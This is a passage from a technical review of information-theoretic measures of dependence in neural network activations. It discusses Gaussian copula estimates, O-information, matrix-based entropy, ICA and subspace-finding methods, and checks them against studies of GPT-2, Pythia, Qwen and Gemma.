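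Outliers have the opposite effect. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) gives an example in which nearly all samples sit exactly at (1, 1) and a small fraction come from a narrow Gaussian around the origin, where X and Y are independent. Within each group, X carries no information about Y, so the mutual information over all samples cannot exceed the entropy of the group label. If the small group holds 0.1% of the samples and has a standard deviation of 0.01, that limit is 0.008 nats, but the correlation is 0.9999 and the formula returns 4.3 nats. This example refuted an earlier claim by Kraskov and colleagues that a covariance matrix alone implies a lower bound on mutual information.

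### The Gaussian copula method

Both errors come from the marginals, and one can remove them by reshaping each coordinate first. Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2017), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, apply this idea to brain recordings. For N recorded activations, the method has three steps:

1. Rank the N values of each coordinate and divide each rank by N + 1, which gives a percentile.
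2. Replace each percentile with the standard normal value at that percentile. The 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96, for example.
3. Compute the correlation matrix R of the new values and return −½ ln det R.

For the exponentials of two Gaussians, the second step recovers the original Gaussians and the estimate returns to 0.51 nats. The method also limits the influence of outliers. Suppose 0.1% of tokens have enormous values in two coordinates that are otherwise independent. The ordinary correlation between the coordinates can be close to 1, but after the conversion it is about 0.01.

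The population value, meaning the value that an unlimited sample would give, is a lower bound on the total correlation. The proof is short:

1. The conversion applies a strictly increasing function to each coordinate separately, so it does not change the total correlation. Call the converted vector Z.
2. Every coordinate of Z is standard normal, so the marginal entropies add up to exactly (d/2) ln(2πe).
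3. Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Therefore h(Z) ≤ ½ ln[(2πe)ᵈ det R].
4. Subtracting the joint entropy from the marginal entropies gives TC ≥ −½ ln det R.

The ordinary correlation matrix gives no such bound because step 2 fails. The Gaussian formula then overestimates both the marginal entropies and the joint entropy, so their difference, the estimated total correlation, can be too high or too low.

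The proof assumes continuous coordinates, but ReLU neurons output many exact zeros, which tie in the ranking. The bound still holds if ties are broken at random, independently for each neuron, because adding independent noise to each coordinate cannot increase total correlation.

Foster and Grassberger point out that such a bound can also expose faulty estimators. If a neural estimator returns less than the population value of −½ ln det R, its estimate is too low, even if its output looks stable.

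### Dependence that leaves no correlation

The bound can be far below the true value. For example, three standard normal variables can have independent magnitudes and signs related by XOR, where fair coin flips set the first two signs and the third is negative exactly when those two differ. Any two of the variables are independent, so R is the identity matrix and the method returns 0. But the samples fill only four of the eight octants, at twice the density that independence would give. The log ratio is ln 2 at every sample, so the total correlation is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

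A layer with 4,096 coordinates could contain 1,365 such triples, together sharing 946 nats. More samples would not help a covariance-based estimate detect this, because its population value is zero. A mixture of Gaussian copulas, like the one in the vector copula estimator, could represent the pattern, but it has more parameters to fit.

The plain Gaussian formula cannot identify independent directions because of the same limitation. Once the data have been rescaled to make R the identity, R stays the identity under every rotation, so independent component analysis has to rely on the data's non-Gaussian shape.

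### Upward bias from limited samples

Chance correlations make the estimate from a finite sample too high. For independent coordinates, the average square of a sample correlation r is about 1/N. When all correlations are small, −½ ln det R is about half the sum of r² over the d(d − 1)/2 pairs. The bias is therefore about

d(d − 1)/(4N).

For 4,096 coordinates and 100,000 samples, the method returns about 42 nats when the true value is zero. With a million samples, it returns about 4 nats. With 10,000 samples, the bias is about 490 nats, higher than the approximation gives. If the number of samples does not exceed the number of coordinates, det R is zero and the estimate is infinite.

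Ince and colleagues give a correction for Gaussian entropies that depends only on N and the number of dimensions:

corrected h = ½ { ln[(2πe)ᵈ det Σ] − d ln[2/(N − 1)] − [ψ((N − 1)/2) + … + ψ((N − d)/2)] },

where ψ is the digamma function and Σ is now the sample covariance matrix. Applying it to the joint entropy and to each marginal removes the bias if the samples are independent and Gaussian. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so a million tokens contain fewer than a million independent samples and the correction is too small. It is also too small if the lengths of activation vectors vary from token to token, since this makes chance correlations larger.

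A more cautious method uses separate activations to estimate R and to evaluate it. The density of a Gaussian copula, which *Multivariate Gaussian Copula Mutual Information to Estimate Functional Connectivity* gives in full, has the logarithm

ln c(z) = −½ ln det R − ½ zᵀ(R⁻¹ − I)z,

where z is the converted activation and I is the identity matrix. If the conversion to normal values is accurate, the average of ln c(z) over held-out activations has an expected value no higher than the total correlation. Chance correlations in R now make the estimate too low instead of too high.

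### O-information

Total correlation measures the amount of dependence but not its form. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information*, proposed O-information to separate two forms. Variables are redundant when several of them carry copies of the same information. They are synergistic when some of their dependence appears only in the whole group. O-information is the difference

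Ω = TC − DTC,

where DTC is the dual total correlation:

DTC = h(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σⱼ h(Xⱼ | all the others).

The last term adds up the uncertainty left in each variable once all the others are known, so DTC measures the randomness that at least two variables share. A positive Ω means redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means synergy dominates. For two variables, Ω is always zero.

Three copies of a fair bit have a total correlation of 2 ln 2 and a dual total correlation of ln 2, so Ω = ln 2. Two independent fair bits and their XOR have a total correlation of ln 2 and a dual total correlation of 2 ln 2, so Ω = −ln 2. If each of three variables contains one bit from each system, Ω is zero although the total correlation is 3 ln 2. A value of Ω near zero can therefore come from independence or from strong redundancy and synergy that cancel.

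The Gaussian copula gives no bound on Ω. An equivalent formula shows the reason:

Ω = −(n − 2) TC(all n variables) + Σⱼ TC(all except Xⱼ).

The method underestimates every total correlation here, but the first enters with a minus sign and the others with a plus sign. The error in Ω can therefore go either way, as two sets of three standard normal variables show:

| How the variables depend on one another | True TC | True Ω | Gaussian copula TC | Gaussian copula Ω |
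|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs obey XOR, magnitudes independent | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| All three magnitudes are above their median or all three are below, signs independent | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

### O-information during grokking

Grokking is when a network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) used O-information to look for signs of it before it happens. They trained a network with 250 ReLU neurons in its hidden layer to add two numbers modulo 97, training on 40% of the possible sums and using five random seeds per setting.

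They clustered the neurons into 10 groups and used the Gaussian copula to estimate Ω for every combination of two or more groups, 1,013 in all. They took the lowest value as the measure of synergy and the highest as the measure of redundancy. With a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.1, synergy rose early, fell, and rose again before the network generalized. With a weight decay of 2.0, a single larger rise led directly to generalization. Networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 never generalized, and their synergy stayed lower.

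Clauw and colleagues suggest an early peak in synergy could predict grokking, but say this needs checking with more models and statistical tests. They also trained the most synergistic groups of neurons alone. At a weight decay of 2.0, these groups generalized in fewer epochs than the full network, although their difference from the remaining neurons was not large.

Sampling bias is negligible with 10 groups and thousands of sums, but the Gaussian assumption is a poor fit for this task. Two random numbers and their sum modulo 97 are pairwise independent, yet any two of them determine the third. Their Ω is −ln 97 ≈ −4.57 nats, but the Gaussian copula estimate would be zero. Neurons that represented the three numbers separately would therefore be highly synergistic, but this synergy would not affect the measured curves. Clauw and colleagues also rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, so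 the curves show when synergy changed but not how much there was.

### Synergy between attention heads

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, January 2026) applied a related idea to language models in a larger study. The researchers had models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families answer 60 prompts with 100 tokens each. At each token, they recorded the length of the output vector of every attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention block. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts instead of heads. Experts are alternative feed-forward blocks, and the model chooses among them for each token.

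For each pair of heads, they measured the information that the two current values together carry about the two values at the next token, and used integrated information decomposition to split it into 16 terms. They defined synergy as the information available only from both heads together at both times, and redundancy as the information that each head carries on its own at both times. They then ranked the heads by average synergy and again by average redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other for each head.

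Heads in the middle layers scored as mostly synergistic, and those in early and late layers as mostly redundant. Pythia-1B lacked this pattern at the start of training and developed it gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to random heads, while adding it to redundant heads had the least effect. The group also fine-tuned half of the heads in a small mathematics model with reinforcement learning, five times for each choice of heads. Training the synergistic half outperformed training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations. Supervised fine-tuning showed no such difference.

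These interventions are good evidence that the ranking identifies heads that matter, but weaker evidence that those heads matter because of synergy. Riedl and Rosas (October 2026) noted in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the result concerns only synergy between pairs, so it would not show an interaction that needs three heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length of an output vector is a crude summary of its content.

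The definition of redundancy raises a further problem. Riedl and Rosas describe it as the minimum-information rule, under which the redundancy of two sources is the smaller of the amounts of information that each carries about the target. They call the rule standard for Gaussian variables but possibly unsuitable for others. Even for Gaussians, it can produce synergy without interaction. Suppose two heads vary independently and each shares I nats with its own next value. Each head then carries I nats about the pair's future, and the rule counts these as the same I nats although they concern different heads. Solving for the 16 terms then gives 2I nats of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. The middle layers could therefore rank as synergistic partly because their heads fluctuate independently.

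Covariance methods can also measure interactions among more than two variables. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) gives formulas for the synergy of any number of Gaussian sources, using determinants of covariance matrices. The total synergy is easy to compute for hundreds of heads, but splitting it by the number of heads involved would take around 10³⁰ operations for 32 heads. Because the formulas depend only on covariances, they return zero when the signs of three normal variables obey XOR.

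### Synergy as the default

Synergy is weak evidence of learning if most systems are synergistic anyway. *Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, October 2026) reported that most random Gaussian systems are. Among all possible correlation matrices for three variables, about 63% by volume have a negative Ω, which indicates synergy. For eight variables, it took more than a thousand random draws to find one system with a positive Ω. The paper's formula gives an average Ω of −7.1 nats for 10 variables and about −192 nats for 100.

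The size of this baseline depends on how the random covariance matrices are drawn. Liardi and colleagues drew them from a Wishart distribution with ν = n, which amounts to estimating the covariances of n independent variables from about n samples, so chance correlations are very strong. With 10 variables and ν = 100, the average Ω is only about −0.007 nats. This is still negative, so a slightly negative Ω is weak evidence of learned structure in a network.

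The way variables depend on each other can also determine the sign of Ω. Liardi and colleagues prove that Ω is never negative for a Markov chain, in which each variable depends only on the one before. The successive layers of a plain feed-forward network form such a chain, so Ω measured across whole layers would show redundancy whether or not the network had been trained.

Their other main result is that fitting a single Gaussian to samples from a mixture of Gaussians loses synergy. They compared Ω before and after fitting. The fitted Gaussians matched the means and covariances to within about 1%, but had a consistently higher Ω and less dependence overall, which indicates the loss of synergy. The loss grew with the number of variables.

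Raw synergy is therefore common in random systems, and Gaussian estimates miss part of it. The untrained networks that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used for comparison are a better baseline than zero, because they have the same architecture as the trained networks and their synergy is measured with the same estimator. Liardi and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows whether real systems are as synergistic as random ones.

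### Are residual streams Gaussian?

Activation values in small GPT-2 and Pythia models have heavier tails than a Gaussian when pooled over all coordinates of a layer. A logistic distribution usually fits them better, and small secondary peaks often appear on both sides of the main one. This is only weak evidence that single coordinates are non-Gaussian, because pooling Gaussians with different variances also produces heavy tails. The shape of the joint distribution matters more than that of the marginals, because the Gaussian copula method makes every marginal Gaussian.

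*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives evidence on the joint shape of activations in the middle layers of ten language models, recorded on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. A single direction, the first principal component, accounted for between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance, with 97% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

A Gaussian can have one dominant direction, so these shares alone do not contradict the Gaussian assumption. But the variance comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text reduced the share from 97% to 3%. So the distribution is a mixture of ordinary tokens and a rare, distant group, much like Foster and Grassberger's example. Two coordinates that both become massive at the first position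 can have a correlation near 1 or −1, even if they are independent at every other position.

The effect on the Gaussian joint entropy is smaller than these percentages suggest. The log-determinant of the covariance matrix weights all directions equally, so doubling the variance of any one of them adds ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats. Directions with almost no variance can matter more, because the entropy falls without limit as their variance approaches zero. In measures based on shares of variance, the effect of doubling a direction's variance depends on its share.

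### Matrix-based entropy

The best-known layer-wise "entropy" of language models is a version of the eigenvalue entropy calculated earlier for the two Gaussians. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, place N activations in the rows of a matrix Z and form the Gram matrix K = ZZᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of activations. They divide the eigenvalues of K by their sum, which gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and compute

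S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

This is the most common member of a family that raises the shares to a power α:

S_α = ln(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α),

and S is its limit as α approaches 1. The largest possible value is the logarithm of N or of the number of dimensions, whichever is smaller. One can read e raised to the power S as the number of directions that the activations effectively use. "Prompt entropy" applies the formula to the tokens of one text, and "dataset entropy" applies it to the average activations of many texts.

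In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models. BERT, which reads text in both directions, had high entropy throughout, and Mamba, which does not use attention, had a flatter curve. An image model that predicts one patch after another also showed the dip, but four other vision transformers did not. Skean and colleagues concluded that predicting the next element leads a network to filter information in its middle layers. They also found that some intermediate layer usually gave better text embeddings than the final layer, by 2% to 16% on average over 32 tasks.

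The measure may be useful for choosing layers, but it can be zero even when the activations have high Shannon entropy. Suppose a network maps 1,000 equally likely inputs to 1, 2, …, 1,000 times the same nonzero vector. All the activations lie on one line, so the Gram matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue and S = 0. But each input has a different activation, so the Shannon entropy of the activations and their mutual information with the input are both ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. Skean and colleagues state that this mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the activations, which they interpret as the matrix-based entropy S. The bound holds for Shannon entropy, but this example shows that it can fail for S.

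Matrix-based entropy can also move in the opposite direction to differential entropy. A 4,096-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction has a differential entropy of 5,812 nats and, given enough samples, a matrix-based entropy of ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats. Raising the variance of one direction until it holds 97% of the total increases the differential entropy by 5.9 nats, because the distribution covers more volume, but reduces the matrix-based entropy to 0.4 nats. If that direction is one of the axes, the total correlation between the original coordinates stays at zero.

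### How one token produces the dip

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the middle-layer dip to massive activations on the first token. Their argument bounds the largest eigenvalue λ₁ of the Gram matrix for one text. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and a the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then

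λ₁ ≥ M + aR.

The eigenvalues add up to M + R, so the largest share is at least p = (M + aR)/(M + R). Entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other r − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, which gives

S ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1).

If the first activation in a text of 1,024 tokens is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, S cannot exceed 0.015 nats, even with a = 0. Without the long first activation, S could be as high as 6.9 nats. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the bound nearly equalled the measured entropy in the layers of Pythia-410M with massive activations.

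They then tested the cause of the entropy dip in LLaMA3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token. The norm of that token's activation stayed within a factor of two of those of the other tokens, and entropy in the middle layers stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations arise at several layers, and the dip disappeared only when they removed the contributions at all of those layers.

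When every text begins with the same special token, the activation at the first position is identical for all texts, because that position cannot attend to any other token. Most of the apparent compression therefore comes from a constant vector, which carries no information about the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still regard the dip as a stage of computation, because massive activations also draw attention towards the first token, which reduces the mixing of information between positions. Their claim is about how the model processes text and does not require the other activations to lose information.

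The simple remedy of leaving out the first position before computing the entropy does not work for every model. Delisle and Tan found that one direction in Qwen-2.5-7B still held 99.7% of the variance after that position was removed.

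## Finding independent directions without the joint density

Although measuring total correlation requires the joint entropy, we can compare the total correlations along two sets of axes without it if one set is a rotation of the other. Rotation doesn't change the joint entropy, so the joint entropy cancels when we subtract one total correlation from the other. For the two Gaussians with correlation 0.8, rotating the axes by 45 degrees lowers the sum of the marginal entropies from 2.838 to 2.327 nats, so the total correlation also falls by 0.511 nats.

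Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, derive the general rule. If a matrix W turns a vector z into y = Wz, and we split y into blocks y₁, …, y_M, then

TC(y₁; …; y_M) = Σ h(y_m) − h(z) − ln |det W|.

The last term is zero for an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, so the rotation with the lowest sum of block entropies also has the lowest total correlation.

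If every block is a single coordinate, comparing two bases of a 2,048-dimensional activation takes 4,096 one-dimensional entropy estimates, each easy with a million samples. But small biases add up, so if every estimate in only one basis is 0.001 nats too low, the difference between the two sums is off by about 2 nats. The comparison should also use fresh activations, because an optimized rotation partly fits chance patterns in the sample used to find it.

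### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is this search for single coordinates. It first whitens the data with a linear map that removes all correlations and gives every direction a variance of 1. It then looks for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the coordinate entropies.

Every coordinate then has variance 1 after any rotation, so its entropy is at most 1.419 nats, the entropy of a Gaussian. Minimizing the sum of these entropies therefore makes the coordinates less Gaussian. For example, a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, has an entropy of 1.347 nats at variance 1. If a rotation turned 2,048 coordinates with Gaussian marginals into coordinates with Laplace marginals, the total correlation would fall by about 148 nats.

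FastICA, a standard algorithm, replaces each coordinate's entropy with the average of a simple function of that coordinate, usually ln cosh, and searches for directions that make this average extreme. Its result therefore only approximates the rotation with the lowest total correlation.

Even the best rotation may leave much dependence between the components. *Spectral Mixture Decomposition by Least Dependent Component Analysis* points out that most real signals have no exact decomposition into independent linear sources, and suggests "least dependent component analysis" as a more accurate name than "independent component analysis".

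### ICA on residual streams

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used ICA as a baseline, but limited it to about 4 million residual-stream activations because it converged slowly. In June 2026, Liu and Han published a faster version that runs on GPUs and applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, with one million activations per layer.

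They make three changes to the usual procedure. They scale every activation to length 1 before whitening, which limits the influence of extremely long vectors. If a fit fails the usual requirement that all components stabilize, they accept it once 95% have. If a layer still doesn't converge, they halve the number of components and try again.

With raw activations and the strict rule, FastICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling the activations raised this to 8, and the 95% rule raised it to 10. Where Liu and Han had to reduce the number of components, ICA gives only some of the directions, so it cannot describe the total correlation of the whole activation.

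Scaling also puts all the vectors on a sphere, so their exact total correlation is normally infinite unless one adds noise. Adding a tiny amount of noise after whitening, equal in every direction, would hardly affect a comparison between rotations.

Liu and Han used excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, to measure how far each direction was from Gaussian. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution. In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian and ICA directions had by far the heaviest tails. A random direction combines many coordinates, and such sums tend to look Gaussian even when the coordinates are not jointly Gaussian, so the result for random directions is not evidence that activations are jointly Gaussian.

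Excess kurtosis is also a poor measure of how much total correlation has fallen. Suppose a coordinate is a standard Gaussian except for one sample in 10,000, which comes from a Gaussian 20 times as wide. Its excess kurtosis is about 44, but its entropy is only about 0.02 nats below that of a Gaussian with the same variance. The Laplace coordinate has a much lower excess kurtosis, but its entropy is further below that of a Gaussian with the same variance.

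### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually find interpretable directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. ICA returns at most one direction per dimension and doesn't require training a network.

Liu and Han drew 50 ICA components at random from each model to test whether people could interpret them. Annotators gave 127 of the 150 a high-confidence label, such as "after" or "gaming language". A second expert wrote new prompts that should or should not activate each of these 127 components, and judged 121 of the labels supported and the other 6 partly supported. Components with higher kurtosis usually needed less preceding text to activate, which makes their labels easier to check.

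Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The first trains a simple classifier on a few selected components, for example to recognize world news. ICA was competitive with public sparse autoencoders on this test and consistently better than PCA. The second test removes the components most associated with one topic and checks whether classifiers for other topics still work. ICA did better when few components were removed, but sparse autoencoders matched or outperformed it when many were. Liu and Han caution that the second test is sensitive to its settings.

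Most ICA directions had a moderately similar counterpart in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but some had almost no counterpart. These comparisons support using ICA to find useful directions with little compute, but they do not measure how independent the directions are.

### From single directions to subspaces

Some quantities need more than one dimension. Suppose a network represents the day of the week as a point on a circle. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. It makes more sense to treat the plane containing the circle as one unit.

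Independent subspace analysis looks for such units. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* splits its objective into two parts:

TC between blocks = TC between all coordinates − sum of the TCs inside the blocks.

A good division therefore keeps strongly dependent coordinates in the same block.

Szabó and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one can run ICA and then sort its directions into blocks. One sufficient condition is that each block has an elliptically symmetric distribution, meaning that its density is constant on ellipsoids. The subspaces of a language model may not meet the theorem's conditions. Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information*, use nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information both to find the components and to group those that remain dependent.

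### Neighbour distance minimization

Huang and Hahn instead learn a rotation that separates whole blocks of directions. Their method, neighbour distance minimization, is based on the idea that many features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", for example, it cannot be any other token. A network can store such features in overlapping directions because it never has to represent two of them at once. Features from different groups do occur together, which favours keeping the groups in perpendicular subspaces.

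In the correct subspace, activations should then lie along a few lines. Suppose a three-dimensional space has one group of three features in the x–y plane and another group of two on the z-axis. Every activation projected onto the x–y plane lies on one of three lines and has close neighbours. Activations projected onto the x–z plane, which mixes the groups, spread over the plane and have more distant neighbours.

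The method works as follows:

1. Multiply each activation h by an orthogonal matrix R and split the result into S blocks. Let u(n,s) be block s of activation n.
2. For each u(n,s), find its nearest neighbour u*(n,s) among the same blocks of other activations.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent, keeping it orthogonal, to reduce

   L = (1/N) Σ_s Σ_n ‖u(n,s) − u*(n,s)‖.

4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks with KSG and divide it by their combined number of dimensions. Merge pairs that exceed a threshold, then continue training.
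5. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn started with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions and searched for neighbours among up to 410,000 activations. The best setting produced 11 to 13 blocks per layer and took about two hours per layer on one H100 GPU.

The threshold is necessary because total correlation cannot determine the number of blocks. Merging two blocks subtracts their mutual information from the total correlation between blocks, so a merge never increases the total correlation, which reaches zero when only one block is left.

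A threshold also allows some dependence to remain. At the value used for GPT-2, 0.04 nats per dimension, two 32-dimensional blocks stay separate if their estimated mutual information is below 2.6 nats. For two 128-dimensional blocks, the limit is 10.2 nats, and KSG cannot produce an estimate that high from fewer than about 43,000 samples. KSG also severely underestimated strong dependence between 64-dimensional vectors in synthetic tests, so large blocks could stay separate even if they are strongly dependent.

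### A toy model with a known answer

Huang and Hahn first tested the method on a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstructs them. The features form two groups of 20. In each group, all features are inactive a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, exactly one is active, with a random strength between 0 and 1.

The trained network stored the two groups in perpendicular subspaces. Since the groups are independent, the total correlation between the correct subspaces is zero. Neighbour distance minimization started with six two-dimensional blocks and merged them into two six-dimensional ones. Each final block depended almost entirely on one group, although the method had no access to the features or the network's weights.

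Merging also worked well in a version with four groups. Two pairs of blocks that belonged together had normalized mutual information of 0.55 and 0.49, while every other pair was below 0.03. In larger versions with 160 and 400 features, the final blocks were close to the correct ones. Training sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one block, so Huang and Hahn had to remix blocks at random to help it escape.

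### Patching subspaces in GPT-2

Nobody knows the correct subspaces of a real language model, so Huang and Hahn used activation patching. They ran GPT-2 Small on a prompt and an altered version of it, replaced the original activation's component in one subspace with the component from the altered run, and measured how the output changed. If one subspace holds the altered piece of information, patching that subspace should have a large effect and patching the others should have little.

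The five tests examine computations that earlier researchers had traced in detail. Four use sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the model should predict "Mary". These tests change information about the previous token, or about the position or name of the person giving the drink. The fifth uses sentences about an event that lasted from one year to another, where the model should predict an end year later than the start year.

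The score is the Gini coefficient, which is often used to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 when one of many subspaces has nearly all of the effect. The score could be high just because one very large subspace contains everything, so Huang and Hahn also divided each effect by the subspace's dimension and, separately, by its variance. The table shows each version of the score averaged over the five tests.

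| Subspaces | Raw effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimization | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA, better of two versions | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Original axes | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

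Neighbour distance minimization has the best average score, 0.71 compared with 0.56 for the best baseline. Almost all of that lead comes from the normalized scores, because the raw effects are equally concentrated for both methods. The sparse autoencoder clusters had higher raw scores on two of the five tests. None of the baselines grouped ICA directions into blocks, which would be the closest classical alternative.

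Huang and Hahn chose the settings by their scores on these same tests. Across 24 combinations, the average ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. With activations from a different text collection, the best setting scored 0.61, which is much closer to the baseline. (They also chose the best of many settings for the sparse autoencoder clusters.)

In the test of previous-token information, patching the most influential subspace changed the difference between the model's scores for the two names by 3.60, while patching the second most influential changed it by 0.03. Activations that lay close together in the most influential subspace usually came from texts with the same previous token. Other subspaces at that layer represented the position in the text or the text's general topic, and two of the 11 had no clear interpretation.

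### Two larger models

Huang and Hahn then applied the method to one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, which took about eight hours per layer. They gave the models a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and asked them to complete the same sentence. A model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training.

Two kinds of altered prompt separate recall from copying. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name leaves the model nothing to recall, but it can still copy. Replacing only the first mention makes copying harder but doesn't affect recall.

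Before patching, Qwen gave the copied answer about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace from the prompt with two invented names raised this to 100%, while patching it from the other altered prompt had almost no effect. A different 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. Gemma also had subspaces that mainly affected one mechanism. With the baseline divisions, a subspace that affected one mechanism usually affected the other too.

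This is good evidence that the method finds functional divisions in larger models. The 256-dimensional subspace might store facts, or it might carry the name needed to look them up. Researchers have not traced these computations in Qwen or Gemma in enough detail to tell which.

### Does the loss minimize total correlation?

The link between this loss and total correlation is only heuristic, partly because the loss ignores the dimension of each block. The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimate of a block's entropy multiplies the average log distance by the block's dimension d, but the formula in Huang and Hahn's appendix omits this factor. The omission doesn't matter when all blocks have the same size, as they do at the start of training, but merging produces blocks with 32 to 128 or more dimensions. Shortening all distances by 1% lowers the estimated entropy of a 32-dimensional block by 0.32 nats and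 that of a 128-dimensional block by 1.29 nats.

The loss also leaves out the logarithm. Pál, Póczos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs*, help to explain what such a loss measures. They study Rényi entropy, a family of measures with a parameter α:

H_α = ln(∫ p(x)^α dx) / (1 − α).

It becomes ordinary differential entropy as α approaches 1. For a density with bounded range, their result implies that the average nearest-neighbour distance in d dimensions approaches

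c · exp(H_α / d), with α = 1 − 1/d,

where c depends only on d and the number of samples. In 32 dimensions α is about 0.97, so the average distance in one block is almost a function of its ordinary entropy. Leaving out the logarithm is therefore a small problem within a single block, at least with unlimited samples.

It is a larger problem when the loss adds up different blocks. Differentiating the expression shows that the loss weights a small change in a block's entropy by

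(average neighbour distance) / (dimension).

Total correlation weights every block's entropy equally. In one GPT-2 layer, the 32-dimensional blocks had total variances from about 300 to 4,800. If neighbour distances grow in proportion to the spread, the loss gives some blocks four times as much weight as others.

The loss can even fall while total correlation rises. Suppose a 32-dimensional block and a 128-dimensional block both have neighbour distances of 10. If a rotation shortens the distances in the smaller block by 2% and lengthens those in the larger block by 1%, the loss falls by 0.1, but the estimated sum of entropies rises by 0.6 nats.

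Estimating the relationship within even one block requires far more samples than anyone has. For smooth densities in 32 dimensions, the error bound that Pál and colleagues prove halves only when the number of samples grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁹.

The obvious correction is to minimize the sum of d times the average log distance. Huang and Hahn report that adding the logarithm did not help in the toy model or in preliminary experiments with language models. They judged success by whether the blocks separated features or concentrated patching effects, so this result doesn't show that their original loss lowers total correlation more. The logarithm also puts heavy weight on very short distances, which may make training less stable.

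They also tried to minimize dependence more directly, with less success. Training R against a MINE critic barely reduced the mutual information between two blocks, as measured by KSG. Training R to prevent a network from predicting one block from the other worked better, but still left more mutual information than a version of the neighbour method that repeatedly splits blocks.

KSG estimates of mutual information between pairs of blocks fell considerably after training in GPT-2, Qwen and Gemma, which is some evidence that the method reduces dependence. These estimates are unreliable in high dimension, but they come from a different formula than the training loss. In Qwen, many blocks of the original axes were already nearly independent by this measure.

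### Causal evidence without a value for total correlation

The patching results do not depend on the entropy argument. Huang and Hahn learned the subspaces from activations alone, without using the model's answers or specifying which information to separate. If the blocks were arbitrary, one of them would be unlikely to control previous-token information. As a direct comparison, random rotations scored 0.21 on average.

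Patching does depend on independence in another way, because it combines one block from one activation with the remaining blocks from another. If the blocks are strongly dependent, the combined vector may be one the network never produces, and its effect may come from a pathway that is normally inactive. Earlier researchers had found misleading patching results of this kind.

When the two activations are drawn independently, the mutual information between the patched block and the rest measures how far the distribution of patched vectors is from the real one. This mutual information is never larger than the total correlation between all the blocks, so low total correlation would make patching more trustworthy. Huang and Hahn argue that their blocks are independent enough to avoid the problem, and support this by inspecting what each block represents.

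But a concentrated patching effect doesn't show that the blocks are independent. Two subspaces could each control a different piece of information even if those pieces usually occur together. For example, a text's topic and its current token are correlated, since the word "enzyme" is much more common in biology texts than in sports reports.

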